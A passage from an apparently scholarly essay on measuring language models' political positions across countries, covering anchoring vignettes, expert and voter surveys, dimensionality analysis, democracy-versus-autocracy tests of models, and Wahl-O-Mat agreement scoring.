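In practice nobody knows the true positions of the vignettes either, so everything on the right-hand side of the equation has to be estimated. The original procedure also discards any respondent with a missing answer, so it would discard everyone in a survey where nobody scores foreign parties.

De la Cerda and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which Christopher Hare and others introduced in 2015. It starts from broad assumptions about every unknown, for example that a shift can lie anywhere between −100 and 100 and that party positions follow a bell curve around zero. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values that fit the experts' scores. The average of the draws for a party is its estimated position, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. If a British expert gave no score for Syriza, the missing score has no effect on the estimates. Parties with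 few scores get wider intervals.

The scale still needs fixed points, because without them one could move every party to the right, lower every expert's shift to compensate, and fit the data equally well. The researchers therefore hold the redistributive party between −1.3 and −1.2 and the small-government party between 1.2 and 1.3. On this new scale, estimated positions run from −1.87 to 1.87.

Real parties help correct for differences between two British experts, because both have scored Labour. Correcting for differences between British and Greek experts as groups depends entirely on the three vignettes, which total six sentences.

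### How much experts differ

The global study covers 434 parties in 48 countries, using surveys conducted in Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States between 2019 and 2023. Across these parties, the experts' raw averages and the corrected positions have a correlation of 0.992.

That correlation can hide large errors in a single country, because it mainly reflects how widely parties are spread over the scale. If experts in one country misplaced all ten of its parties by a full point and experts elsewhere made no errors, the correlation over 434 parties would still exceed 0.99. The sizes of the individual corrections are more informative. After de la Cerda and colleagues rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.022, or about a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. One party in twenty differed by more than 0.057, and the largest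 difference was 0.099, or about one point. For most parties, the correction is therefore smaller than the sampling error in an average of eight experts' scores.

The differences that remain follow geography. The average shift was −0.14 among North American experts and 0.09 among Latin American ones, so the former placed parties too far left and the latter too far right. These numbers are in the units of the corrected scale. If experts put the outer two vignettes about six points apart, one unit is worth roughly two and a half points, which makes the North American shift about a third of a point and the Latin American one about a fifth. Israeli experts exaggerated the distances between parties, with an average stretch of 1.17, and Australian experts slightly understated them, at 0.95. (The article's conclusion has these two countries the wrong way round.)

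Differences in shift were about thirteen times as large between regions as within them, measured by the study's squared error. Comparing raw scores between Sweden and Spain is therefore much safer than between Sweden and Mexico. The experts' own politics mattered less. Experts on the right placed parties slightly further left than experts on the left did, with a predicted gap of 0.15 units between experts at opposite ends of the spectrum. Age and gender made no clear difference.

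Some versions of the statistical model pull each expert towards a common average, which stabilises the estimates but can smooth away real disagreements and hide differential item functioning (DIF). De la Cerda and colleagues based their main results on a version that does not do this, to give any DIF the best chance of showing. The other versions gave largely the same results.

The best evidence for scales other than the economic one comes from Europe. In *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022) used the 2014 CHES wave, which had vignettes for economics, European integration and GAL–TAN, the socio-cultural scale. They estimated positions for 249 parties from the responses of 333 experts. On all three scales, the raw scores and the vignette-corrected scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99.

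Correcting the scores changed the rank order of parties most on European integration and least on GAL–TAN, where Bakker, Jolly and Polk had expected the most trouble because the issues that make up cultural politics vary from country to country. Only 90% of experts had put the European vignettes in the right order, against 97.6% for GAL–TAN. (The 2023 draft of the global study cites the same work as finding more differential item functioning on GAL–TAN, which does not match the published comparison.) Christian Democratic parties moved furthest. Experts had given them an average of 6.3 out of 7 for support of integration, which was higher than the same experts' vignette scores justified. Bakker, Jolly and Polk tentatively suggest that these parties' historical role in building the European Union raised their scores. If so, the correction detected the kind of reputation effect that critics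 of expert surveys have long suspected.

Rank changes were also larger for parties that fewer experts had scored, especially on GAL–TAN and European integration. Some of what looks like DIF in a small country may be noise from having few experts.

### The United States on a common scale

The corrections matter most for American parties because many measurements of language models start from them. American experts placed the welfare-and-market party considerably further left than experts elsewhere did. Correcting for this moves both American parties to the right, the Democrats more than the Republicans. Joe Biden and the Democrats in Congress move the most.

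The 2023 draft places the Democrats much closer to the global centre than the Republicans on the corrected scale. Neither party is among the most extreme in the data. The furthest right on economics is Peru's Renovación Popular, and the furthest left are two Venezuelan parties, the Communists and Tupamaro. The Democrats' position lends some support to the common remark that they would count as moderates abroad, but not to the Political Compass chart's stronger claim that the 2024 Democratic ticket is to the right of many European conservative parties. The correction moved no party in the study by more than about a point, which is not enough to put a centre-left party to the right of Europe's conservatives.

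Struthers, Hare and Bakker (2019), in *Bridging the pond*, tried to connect the two continents with experts instead of vignettes. They recruited scholars who live in the United States but study the politics of Britain, France or Germany, and called them transatlantic experts. Each one scored the American parties as well as those of the European country, which fills in some of the empty cells in the table above. A scholar who has scored both the Democrats and Germany's Social Democrats lets us compare two real parties directly, on immigration or health care as easily as on economics. Struthers and colleagues judge the results encouraging. The weakness is that few people know two party systems equally well, and fewer still know both Mexico's and Sweden's.

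Their survey also contained vignettes, and the average economic scores, which Struthers and colleagues give in their appendix, reveal something that a correlation would hide:

| Invented party | US specialists | UK specialists | France specialists | Germany specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active government, steep redistribution | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Social market economy | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
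| Small government | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The specialists on American politics put the social market party more than a point further left than the specialists on Europe did, but put the redistributive party slightly further right. The two groups agreed about the small-government party. Both groups lived in the United States, so the difference seems to come from the parties they study rather than where they live.

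A shift and a stretch together make a straight line, which cannot fit this pattern. A line that matches the American scores for the two outer parties predicts about 4.9 for the middle one, but the Americans gave it 3.6. The equation would spread that error over all the parties, correcting the moderate left too little and the others too much. The study was a pilot with only 36 experts in the main economic analysis. In simulations, it missed many half-point differences but had a better than 90% chance of detecting a one-point difference on the social market party. The large American gap on the middle vignette in the later global study is further evidence of the pattern. The mismatch occurs just left of centre, where conversational models often score.

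### Voters and the cultural left

Ordinary voters have less practice than experts at comparing parties. So researchers who compare a model with a country's voters, using surveys in which people place themselves on a left–right scale, need to know whether voters also share a scale.

Lin and Lee, in *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine European countries in early 2020. Respondents placed three invented parties and then themselves on an eleven-point scale. The parties differed on four subjects at once: regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity. To express the amount of DIF in one number, Lin and Lee split the variation in the scores into parts:

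R = (country + country-by-vignette) / (vignette + country + country-by-vignette)

Each term is a variance. The vignette term is large when people see the three parties as far apart, as they should. The country term is large when people in some countries place all three parties further right than people in other countries do. The country-by-vignette term is large when countries differ on particular parties, for example if Poles place only the right-wing party further right. R excludes disagreement among people in the same country. It is 0 if nationality makes no difference to the scores and approaches 1 if nationality matters far more than the descriptions do.

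Lin and Lee calculated R for their own survey and for earlier studies:

| What respondents rated | R |
|---|---|
| Political influence, including China and Mexico | 0.903 |
| Left–right, voters in nine European countries | 0.112 |
| Political interest, two studies | 0.069 and 0.033 |
| Democracy in African countries | 0.054 |
| Economic left–right, European party experts | 0.011 |

They conclude that voters do only slightly worse than experts. However, the voters' R is ten times the experts', and the two values are not strictly comparable because R depends on how the vignettes are written. If national differences contribute a variance of 0.5, R is 0.11 with moderately different vignettes (variance 4) but 0.05 with more extreme ones (variance 9). R is therefore better for comparing countries within one survey than for comparing surveys.

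Respondents in Poland and Hungary placed the invented parties very differently from those in the seven other countries. Lin and Lee point to the history of party competition there. In post-communist countries, left-wing parties have often been economically conservative, and right-wing populists have more recently won over many of the left's traditional voters. A vignette about a party that supports free markets and opposes cultural diversity describes a familiar kind of right-wing party in Germany. But Poland's Law and Justice party combined traditional values with generous child benefits, so a Polish respondent may find it hard to say how far right the invented party is.

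A larger survey, reported in *Who's left, who's right?* (Gere, Kollár and Stefkovics, 2025), found more serious differences. Interviewers telephoned 30,000 people in 30 European countries and asked them to place two invented individuals, one leftist and one rightist, on a left-right scale. The descriptions of these individuals dealt with cultural matters. Their average placements, the distance between them and even their order varied significantly between countries. Gere and colleagues conclude that Europeans do not perceive the cultural side of left and right in the same way, and they advise researchers to correct for this or at least acknowledge it.

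This seems to contradict the finding that GAL–TAN is the most comparable of the three expert scales, but both the respondents and the task were different. CHES experts place cultural positions on a scale whose ends the survey defines in cultural terms. Gere and colleagues' respondents had to place them on a scale marked only left and right, so they had to decide whether, for example, religious tradition belongs on the right. People can disagree about that even when they agree on who is more traditional. This is a good reason to measure models on separate economic and cultural scales with described ends, rather than give them a single unexplained left–right score.

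### Different meanings of left and right

Lin and Lee distinguish three reasons why equal left–right scores may not mean the same thing. People may base their answers on something other than policy, such as party loyalty; they may think of different policies; or they may think of the same policies but use the numbers differently. Anchoring vignettes address only the last problem. Each vignette describes a party's policies, so that respondents consider the same ones, and the researcher sees which number each respondent gives them.

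Vignettes can miss differences in which issues experts weigh most heavily. Suppose two experts give each of the three vignettes the same score, so the vignettes show no difference in how they shift or stretch the scale. Both then score the general left–right position of a real party that favours high welfare spending and strict limits on abortion. One thinks mainly of the welfare spending and gives it 3, while the other thinks mainly of abortion and gives it 8. The equation cannot reconcile those scores. It would treat the gap as random error, or as a real difference between the parties if the experts came from different countries and were scoring similar parties.

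*Anchoring the Experts* quotes Benoit and Laver's observation that what experts mean by left and right varies from country to country in plausible ways. The good results for the economic scale therefore do not carry over to the general one. De la Cerda and colleagues say that the general scale, and questions about democracy, would need their own vignettes. When respondents put vignettes in the wrong order, as in Gere and colleagues' survey, it can be a sign that they understand the scale differently. The wrong order does not show what they meant, however, and no choice of α and a positive β will correct it.

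### Using vignettes with language models

Asking a language model to score the three vignettes tests how well it rates parties but does not measure the model's own placement. A model could score the small-government party at exactly 8 and still recommend higher taxes in every answer, because scoring a text does not require agreeing with it.

The test would still be useful wherever a model does the rating. Suppose a researcher has a model score Swedish parties in Swedish and Mexican parties in Spanish. The model gives the vignettes scores of 2, 5 and 8 in Swedish, and 3, 6 and 9 in Spanish. If the translations are sound, its Spanish scores are a point too high relative to its Swedish ones, and the researcher can subtract one from each Mexican party's score before comparing the countries. If the Spanish scores are instead 2, 3 and 8, the distortion is not linear, as with the American specialists,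 and subtracting a constant would make some parties' scores less accurate. The researcher would then need more vignettes around the centre or a different rater.

Such a check could change the conclusion of Rozado's European study. Its rater, GPT-4o-mini, labelled most of the policy recommendations left-leaning. If it also labels the welfare-and-market vignette left-leaning, as an American specialist might, some of those recommendations are probably policies that many European centre-right parties accept. Mixing a few dozen short texts with known positions among the recommendations would show what the rater counts as left-leaning.

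Some precautions for models differ from those for human experts. A hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred experts, because they all share any distortion the model has, and repeating the question removes only random error. The CHES vignettes are public, so a model may have learned their intended order during training. Describing the same policies in different words would guard against this. Models' answers also depend on the prompt, so a correction estimated with one set of instructions may not apply to another.

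Measuring the model's own placement requires a different design, in which other people score the model's answers. The researcher could collect a model's answers on taxes, welfare and regulation, remove its name, and give them to country experts together with the vignettes. The model then has its own position X in the equation, as a party does, and the estimate removes each expert's shift and stretch. If experts in Sweden and Mexico score the same text, it is also another bridge between their countries. If the model answers differently in Swedish and Spanish, the researcher should enter the two texts as separate parties, with translations so that both groups can read both. The distance between their estimated positions would then measure how much the model's answers changed, apart from any difference in how Swedish and Mexican experts use the scale.

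One could also follow the original survey method and have the model place itself on the scale before it scores the vignettes. King's simplest correction uses only the respondent's position relative to the vignettes, not the numbers themselves. The respondent can be below the first vignette, level with it, between the first and second, and so on, so three vignettes give seven possible positions. A model that gives itself a 5 and the welfare-and-market party a 6 would be placed to the left of that party, even if a 5 sounds centrist. This corrects only the model's description of itself, and one would still have to compare that description with the model's policy answers to see whether they match.

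Most researchers will use published party scores rather than run a new expert survey. For comparisons within Europe, the raw CHES averages are adequate on all three scales that Bakker, Jolly and Polk tested, with some caution about European integration. For comparisons between regions, the corrected economic scores are better, although their European data come from the 2019 wave and miss newer parties. Only the economic vignettes appeared in every regional survey, so there is no equivalent check for a claim that a model is more culturally liberal by Brazilian standards than by German ones. On economics, a raw 4 from a typical Latin American expert corresponds to about 3.8 once the regional shift is removed. That adjustment is smaller than the sampling error in many party scores, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between a model's placements in Sweden and Mexico is not evidence of a difference.

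## How many dimensions a party system has and what left and right mean

Correcting expert scores makes a 4 on the economic scale roughly comparable between Sweden and Mexico, but the economy may not be what divides the parties in both countries. In political science, a dimension is a pattern in which a party's position on one question predicts its positions on many others. If parties that want higher taxes also want looser abortion laws and more immigration, a party's tax policy predicts the rest, and a single line describes the parties well. If tax policy doesn't predict abortion policy, a single line will put some parties next to others they disagree with on half the issues.

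In *The struggle over dimensionality*, De Vries and Marks (2012) distinguish a priori from a posteriori methods of finding dimensions. In an a priori method, researchers decide beforehand which questions belong together, as in the CHES questions on economics and GAL–TAN. In an a posteriori method, they look for groupings in the answers, often with principal component analysis.

### Principal component analysis

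The analysis starts from a table with a row for each party and a column for each question. The researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no question counts for more just because the answers to it were more spread out. A computer then looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from party to party:

component = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ is a party's rescaled answer to question 1 and w₁ is that question's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components. The components' variances add up to the number of questions.

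Take three invented countries where parties answer two economic questions (taxes and welfare) and two cultural ones (abortion and immigration), with high numbers for right-wing or traditional answers. In every country the two economic answers have a correlation of 0.8, and so do the two cultural ones. The countries differ only in how economic answers correlate with cultural ones:

| Country | Correlation of economic with cultural answers | Variance of economy plus culture | Variance of economy minus culture | Variance of each of the other two components |
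|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

In country A, one line from left-wing and liberal to right-wing and traditional captures 80% of the variation (3.2 out of 4). Country B needs two dimensions. Country C also has one dominant line, but it runs from economically left and culturally traditional to economically right and culturally liberal. Country A's line captures only 20% of the variation in country C, so a reader there could learn almost nothing from a language model's score on that line, even if the score were precise.

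Researchers use several rules to decide how many components to keep. One is to keep those with a variance above 1, which account for more variance than a single question does. Another is to plot the variances in descending order and keep those before the curve flattens. The two rules give different results for country C, because a variance of 0.8 is below 1 but well above 0.2. A third, parallel analysis, is to shuffle each column many times and keep only components with more variance than the shuffled data produce.

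Shuffling is a useful check because data sets on parties are small. A German voting questionnaire might have 38 questions but only eight sizeable parties. Data on eight parties can have at most seven components, so the largest would account for at least a seventh of the variation even if the answers were random. The main component also depends on which questions are asked. With ten questions on taxes and one on the constitution, it will almost certainly be about taxes, even in a country where the constitution is the main election issue.

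The researcher also has to interpret the components. In country B, they are the sum and the difference of the economic and cultural positions, and the researcher has to rotate them by 45 degrees to get an economic and a cultural axis. Rotation doesn't change the distances between parties, so the researcher cannot tell from the data alone which pair of axes is right.

To place language models, a researcher should calculate the weights from the parties alone and then apply them to each model's answers, a step called projection. If the researcher calculated the weights from 40 models and eight parties together, the components would mostly describe differences among the models.

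### Equal averages and different neighbours

Suppose one model scores 2 on the economy and 8 on culture, and another scores 5 on both. Each has an average of 5. The table gives their straight-line distances from four invented parties:

| Party (economy, culture) | Average | Distance from model at (2, 8) | Distance from model at (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional workers' party (3, 8) | 5.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
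| Centre party (5, 4) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Green left (2, 2) | 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| National conservatives (8, 8) | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Both models' average scores are exactly halfway between those of the workers' party and the centre party. On two dimensions, however, each model is clearly closest to a different party.

These distances weight the economy and culture equally. A third model at (3, 5) is 2.2 from the centre party and 3.0 from the workers' party. If voters care more about the economy and each economic point counts double, the distance to the centre party rises to 4.1, while the workers' party stays at 3.0 and becomes the closer one. A model's nearest party can therefore differ between two countries whose parties hold identical positions, if voters in those countries weight the two dimensions differently.

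### What voters mean by left and right

A general left–right scale avoids choosing dimensions by letting respondents decide what "left" and "right" mean. *A political Esperanto*, a study that also appears in Lindqvist's *The Inequalities That Divide* (2022), examines those meanings using four surveys from 2008 to 2019. People in Canada, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Israel, Mexico, Spain and the United States described left and right in their own words. Six of the countries had about 600 respondents each, and Germany and Mexico had more than 4,000.

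Most answers were too short to analyse singly. Lindqvist combined them into 48 documents per country, each containing what one kind of respondent wrote about one of the two words, for example what left-wing men under 45 without a degree wrote about "right". A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, then extracted eight topics per country. Each topic got a score for how well it separated the two words:

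D = 2 × (share of the topic found in descriptions of the right) − 1

D is +1 for a topic that occurs only in descriptions of the right and −1 for one that occurs only in descriptions of the left. Multiplying D by each topic's overall importance ranks the topics. The top topic in Germany was social justice, associated with the left, while in Israel it was security and keeping land, associated with the right.

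Lindqvist compared the topics with five theories of what separates left from right. The topics in all eight countries supported the theory that the left wants more equality and the right accepts more inequality. A divide between supporting and resisting change also fitted every country, though Denmark less clearly. A divide over government intervention in the economy fitted every country except Israel, where most topics concerned the conflict with the Palestinians. Religion divided left from right in Germany and Israel but was absent from the Danish, Mexican and Spanish topics. The theory that both sides want equality, but of different kinds, had only modest support.

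Lindqvist concludes that left and right may have a common core. Mueller (2017), in *On the Use of Microsimulation for Investigating Ideological Dissent*, supports part of this with a different method. He paired survey respondents at random and measured how far apart their views were. He found that the left valued income equality in Sweden, France and Britain. Social security did not distinguish the left, because the right also valued it in Sweden and Britain.

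The evidence for a common core is weaker than the result of eight out of eight suggests. The researchers themselves judged which topics fitted which theory, and many topics fitted several. The equality theory is also hard to refute because it allows the relevant inequality to differ between countries. This limits its use for placing models. Even if "left" means "more equal" everywhere, it can refer to taxes in Denmark and to a Palestinian state in Israel, and a model's answer about one does not predict its answer about the other.

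Lindqvist also criticises the economic scale that CHES and the Global Party Survey use, which defines left and right by how active government should be. A party that wanted to raise taxes on the rich and cut them for the poor by the same amount would leave the size of government unchanged, so experts would have trouble placing it. In his analysis of international survey data, attitudes to inequality were a better predictor of where people placed themselves on the left-right scale than attitudes to government intervention. A test for language models should therefore ask about redistribution and the size of the state separately.

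### Economy and culture in voters' own words

Asking about two dimensions instead of one reduces the ambiguity without removing it. Gidron and Tichelbaecker, in *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words*, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of ten Western democracies in June and July 2021. They randomly chose a third of the respondents to describe the economic issues on which parties disagree, and another third to describe the cultural ones. This produced about 7,200 answers with an average of fewer than five words. After translating them into English, Gidron and Tichelbaecker used a topic model to build lists of keywords, and then counted how many answers mentioned each subject. Some of the percentages were:

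| Country | Immigration (cultural question) | Traditional morality (cultural question) | Inequality (economic question) | Environment (economic question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 40 | 5 | 23 | 28 |
| Greece | 41 | 6 | 27 | 1 |
| Poland | 11 | 26 | 17 | 2 |
| Spain | 28 | 12 | 34 | 1 |
| Sweden | 32 | 7 | 26 | 5 |
| Ten-country average | 30 | 9 | 24 | 7 |

The cultural question gave immigration as an example, and the economic one gave inequality, so the averages for those two topics are probably too high. The differences between countries are more reliable because everyone read the same examples. Cultural politics in Germany is largely about immigration, while in Poland it is more about the Church, abortion and sexuality. Across all ten countries, people mentioned the environment more often as an economic issue than as a cultural one, although the "green" in GAL–TAN refers to it.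 Older respondents tended to think of borders and asylum, and younger ones of gay rights and sexism.

Gidron and Tichelbaecker conclude that there are several two-dimensional spaces rather than one. But nearly half of the answers, including many "don't knows", fitted none of their topics, so the survey describes people who follow politics better than it describes everyone else. Experts' GAL–TAN scores can still be comparable, as the vignettes suggested, because they record how traditional a party is rather than which traditions voters argue about. A language model's cultural score, if built mostly from immigration questions, would suit Germany but miss much of what divides Poles.

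### Politicians and the word "right"

The two words can also carry approval or disapproval, which complicates any test that asks a model about them directly. Warode (2025), in *How do elites view ideology?*, studied how candidates for the German parliament described left and right in surveys from 2013, 2017 and 2021, with 900, 700 and 735 respondents. He scored the tone of each description:

sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / all words

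Candidates of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left party wrote warmly about "left" and coldly about "right" in all three years. Candidates of the centre-right Christian Democratic Union (CDU) were much less warm about "right", and those of the liberal Free Democrats were mostly negative about both words. In 2017 and 2021, only candidates of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) were as positive about "right" as left-wing candidates were about "left". Two language-model classifiers gave similar results, and correlations between methods ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Warode links the asymmetry to the memory of Nazism and the centre-right's wish to distance itself from the AfD.

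A model trained on German political writing may have learned the same asymmetry. Its answers could match CDU positions on taxes, policing and immigration even if it avoids describing itself as right-wing, as many CDU politicians do. Tests of how favorably models write about "the right" may partly measure the word's reputation, so in Germany it is safer to place models by their answers to policy questions.

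### Western and post-communist Europe

Economic and GAL–TAN axes suit most of Western Europe, but their relative importance varies by country. Polk and Rovny find that the economy is the main issue dividing the large parties in Scandinavia, whereas cultural and economic conflicts are more closely intertwined in Southern Europe. Members of the Swedish parliament likewise defined left and right mainly in economic terms when researchers asked them in 2022, according to Uppsala University's *What do members of parliament actually mean by left and right?* (2025).

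In many post-communist countries the two axes line up in the opposite direction, as in country C. The usual explanation is that the communist regimes combined state ownership with authoritarian rule, so their opponents wanted both markets and civil liberties. Many people who feared losing their jobs or pensions, meanwhile, also distrusted liberal social change. Slovakia's Smer, for example, calls itself social democratic, yet its government amended the constitution in 2025 to recognise only two sexes. Rovny and Edwards conclude in *Struggle over Dimensionality* that the structure of political conflict in the two halves of Europe "could not be more different", although parties compete by the same logic in both. *Dimensions of political conflict in West and East*, which analyses votes in 22 parliaments, argues that the main dimension is economic in the West and more likely to involve cultural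 issues in the East.

"Eastern Europe" is still too broad a category for placing a model. In a working paper from about 2012, Rovny points out that some of the region's party systems have a Western structure, and that parties compete mainly over economics in some countries and over culture in others. He traces the differences to how parties responded to social divisions that had survived communism. In Lindqvist's survey analysis, economic attitudes predicted left–right self-placement strongly in the Czech Republic, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania, while attitudes to immigrants and ethnic minorities mattered more in Latvia and Hungary.

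Many conversational models appear to favour both redistribution and gay rights, which places them clearly close to some parties in Germany or Sweden. In a country where the parties that favour redistribution are socially conservative and the socially liberal parties favour markets, such a model may not be close to any large party, and a single left–right score would hide that.

### Spain, Japan and India

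Some countries have a conflict that neither axis covers, such as the one in Spain between the central state and regions like Catalonia and the Basque Country. The Basque Nationalist Party and Catalonia's Junts are both to the right of the Socialists on economics, yet in November 2023 they voted to keep the Socialist Pedro Sánchez in office. The alternative was a People's Party government that would have relied on Vox, which wants to abolish regional self-government. GAL–TAN handles this conflict badly because its "nationalist" end does not specify the nation. Catalonia's Republican Left, for example, is socially progressive but wants an independent Catalan state. Some of Gidron and Tichelbaecker's Spanish respondents brought up Catalan independence unprompted, but it was too specific to Spain to fit any of the study's general subjects.

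Japan's parties were long divided over the constitution and defence. Article 9 of the 1947 constitution renounces war and the keeping of armed forces. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party has wanted to revise the constitution since the party was founded in 1955. The Socialists, the main opposition for the next four decades, defended Article 9 and until 1994 held that Japan's Self-Defence Forces violated it. Conservatives were therefore the ones seeking constitutional change, contrary to the idea that the left wants change and the right resists it. Economic policy separated the two parties less clearly, since a Liberal Democratic government completed universal health insurance in 1961. A test of a language model's ideology that leaves out Article 9 and the alliance with the United States would miss the issue on which a Japanese reader would most expect the model to take sides.

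India's two largest parties, Congress and the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), differ only slightly on the economic left-right axis. A Congress government began liberalising the economy in 1991, BJP-led governments continued the process, and both parties have run very large food programmes. They disagree much more about Hindu nationalism and the position of Muslims. Caste is another important division, and many states have their own parties built around a region or language. Because the two largest parties are so close on economics, an error of half a point on that axis can change which one is nearest to a model, so an Indian test needs at least a separate axis for religion and national identity.

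Many Mexican voters attach little meaning to "left" and "right". Only 38% of the Mexicans in Lindqvist's study gave a substantive answer about the terms, compared with 54% to 83% of respondents in the other seven countries. He suggests that competitive democracy was still too recent in Mexico in 2008 for the terms to be familiar. Calling a model left-wing, even accurately, would have told most of those Mexican respondents very little.

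### When to use a shared map

A shared two-dimensional map is defensible when positions on the same issues correlate in each country and the map predicts party positions that were not used to draw it. Researchers can test the predictions by hiding one party's answer to one question, predicting it from the party's place on the map, and repeating this for every party and question. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average answer, the map is missing something. In Spain, the failures would probably cluster on questions about regional powers, which would show that the map needs an axis for them.

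Whether a shared economic axis is enough depends on the purpose of the comparison. It can support the claim that a model gives more redistributive answers in Swedish than in Spanish, but not a claim about which Spanish party the model most resembles, because Spain also has a territorial conflict. Fitting a model's answers to the two CHES axes has the same limitation. To find the nearest party, researchers should use the country's own axes or compare answers issue by issue, and report the shared scores separately.

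### Democracy as a separate dimension

All of these axes describe disagreements about what governments should do. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) meas­ures models on how governments should gain and hold power, with free elections, civil liberties and checks on leaders at one end and concentrated authority at the other. The paper treats this axis as independent of left and right, since left-wing and right-wing governments can both be authoritarian. It tests eight models from early 2025 in English and Mandarin.

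One test used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire of 30 statements on subjects such as obedience and honour. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6, and higher scores indicate more authoritarian attitudes. In English, all eight models scored below the midpoint of 3.5. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86, but the difference between languages was statistically significant for only four models.

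For another test they asked 39 survey-style questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. They converted each answer x, on a scale of 1 to 4, into a score between −1 and +1:

s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5

They then averaged the scores for leaders of democracies and of autocracies. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | English, autocracies | English, democracies | Mandarin, autocracies | Mandarin, democracies |
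|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

All eight models rated democratic leaders higher than autocrats in both English and Mandarin. The gap was narrower in Mandarin for six models and slightly wider for Gemini and Grok 3 Beta. Most models also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin, so autocrats' higher scores in Mandarin partly reflect higher scores for leaders in general. The narrower gap is therefore better evidence of a political difference between the languages than autocrats' higher scores are.

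Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models to name role models of 222 nationalities. Another model classified as authoritarian 36% of the political figures named in English and 42% of those named in Mandarin. The authoritarian figures included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. This is weaker evidence of a preference for authoritarian rule, because some countries have had few or no democratic leaders to name, and the models often seemed to treat "role model" as meaning "important person". Defining the term more strictly reduced the number of authoritarian figures but did not eliminate them.

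The F-scale's statements about discipline and respect for authority overlap with cultural traditionalism, so a model could score high while fully supporting free elections. Direct questions about elections, courts and the press would measure the dimension better.

Whether a model that is neutral between parties should also be neutral on this dimension depends on the question. The case for party neutrality assumes that parties can compete and that voters can remove a government. A model that treated holding an election and cancelling one as equally acceptable would abandon the reason for its neutrality. A model can support free elections, the right to oppose the government and the peaceful transfer of power without being unfair to any party that accepts those rules.

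But parties also disagree about what democracy requires. When Israel's government tried to limit the Supreme Court's powers in 2023, it argued that elected politicians should have more say than judges, while its opponents saw an attack on the main check on the government. A model that labels every such proposal authoritarian takes sides between large parties. It would do better to explain what the law would change and what each side says about it. It is not always clear whether a government is acting on a different view of democracy or undermining it. In Hungary after 2010, the government changed the courts, the media and the electoral system in many steps. Some had precedents elsewhere in Europe, but together they made it much harder for the opposition to win.

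Researchers can at least check whether a model applies the same standard to everyone. They could ask it whether a president may postpone an election during a crisis, using two versions of the question that differ only in whether the president is a socialist or a conservative. If the model's answers oppose the postponement equally in both versions, they favour democracy rather than a party.

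## Placing a model with voting advice questionnaires

Voting advice applications (VAAs) let researchers compare a language model with parties issue by issue, without first deciding how many dimensions a country's politics has. A VAA supplies a list of current national issues, the parties' own answers and a formula for measuring agreement, and the researcher has the model answer the questions instead of a voter. Many published tests use Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has issued before major elections since 2002.

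### How the Wahl-O-Mat is made

According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, 10 to 25 young people, some of them first-time voters, work with political scientists, statisticians and journalists to draft about 100 statements from the parties' election programmes. They cut the list to about 80 that are clear, relevant and balanced between the parties. The parties then answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree", and their executives approve the answers. The team then checks statistically how well each statement separates the parties, drops the weakest, and publishes 38. A model's score therefore reflects only its answers to disputed questions.

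To test a model, a researcher puts each statement into a prompt, tells the model to reply with one of the three options, and usually repeats this several times. bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) gives the points for each pair of answers:

| | Party agrees | Party neutral | Party disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User agrees** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **User neutral** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **User disagrees** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

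agreement = 100 × points earned / points possible

Users can mark statements as important, which doubles both the points earned and the points possible for those statements. Skipped statements do not count toward either total. In bpb's example, a user skips two statements and marks seven of the other 36 as important, so the maximum is 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86 points. One party earns 54 of them, or 62.8%.

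### A model that is always neutral

Suppose a model answers "neutral" to all 38 statements. It earns one point wherever a party took a side and two wherever the party was also neutral. If the party gave n neutral answers, the score is:

agreement = 100 × (38 + n) / 76

The model therefore scores at least 50% with every party, from the Left to the AfD. It scores 58% with a party that was neutral six times, so its "closest" party is the one that was neutral most often. A model that picked among the three options at random would also average 50% with a party that always took a side.

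A percentage from the Wahl-O-Mat is easier to read after subtracting this baseline:

net agreement = 2 × agreement − 100

If no statement counts double, net agreement is the percentage of statements with identical answers minus the percentage with opposite answers. A score of 75% becomes +50, and a score of 50% becomes 0.

### German results from 2024 and 2025

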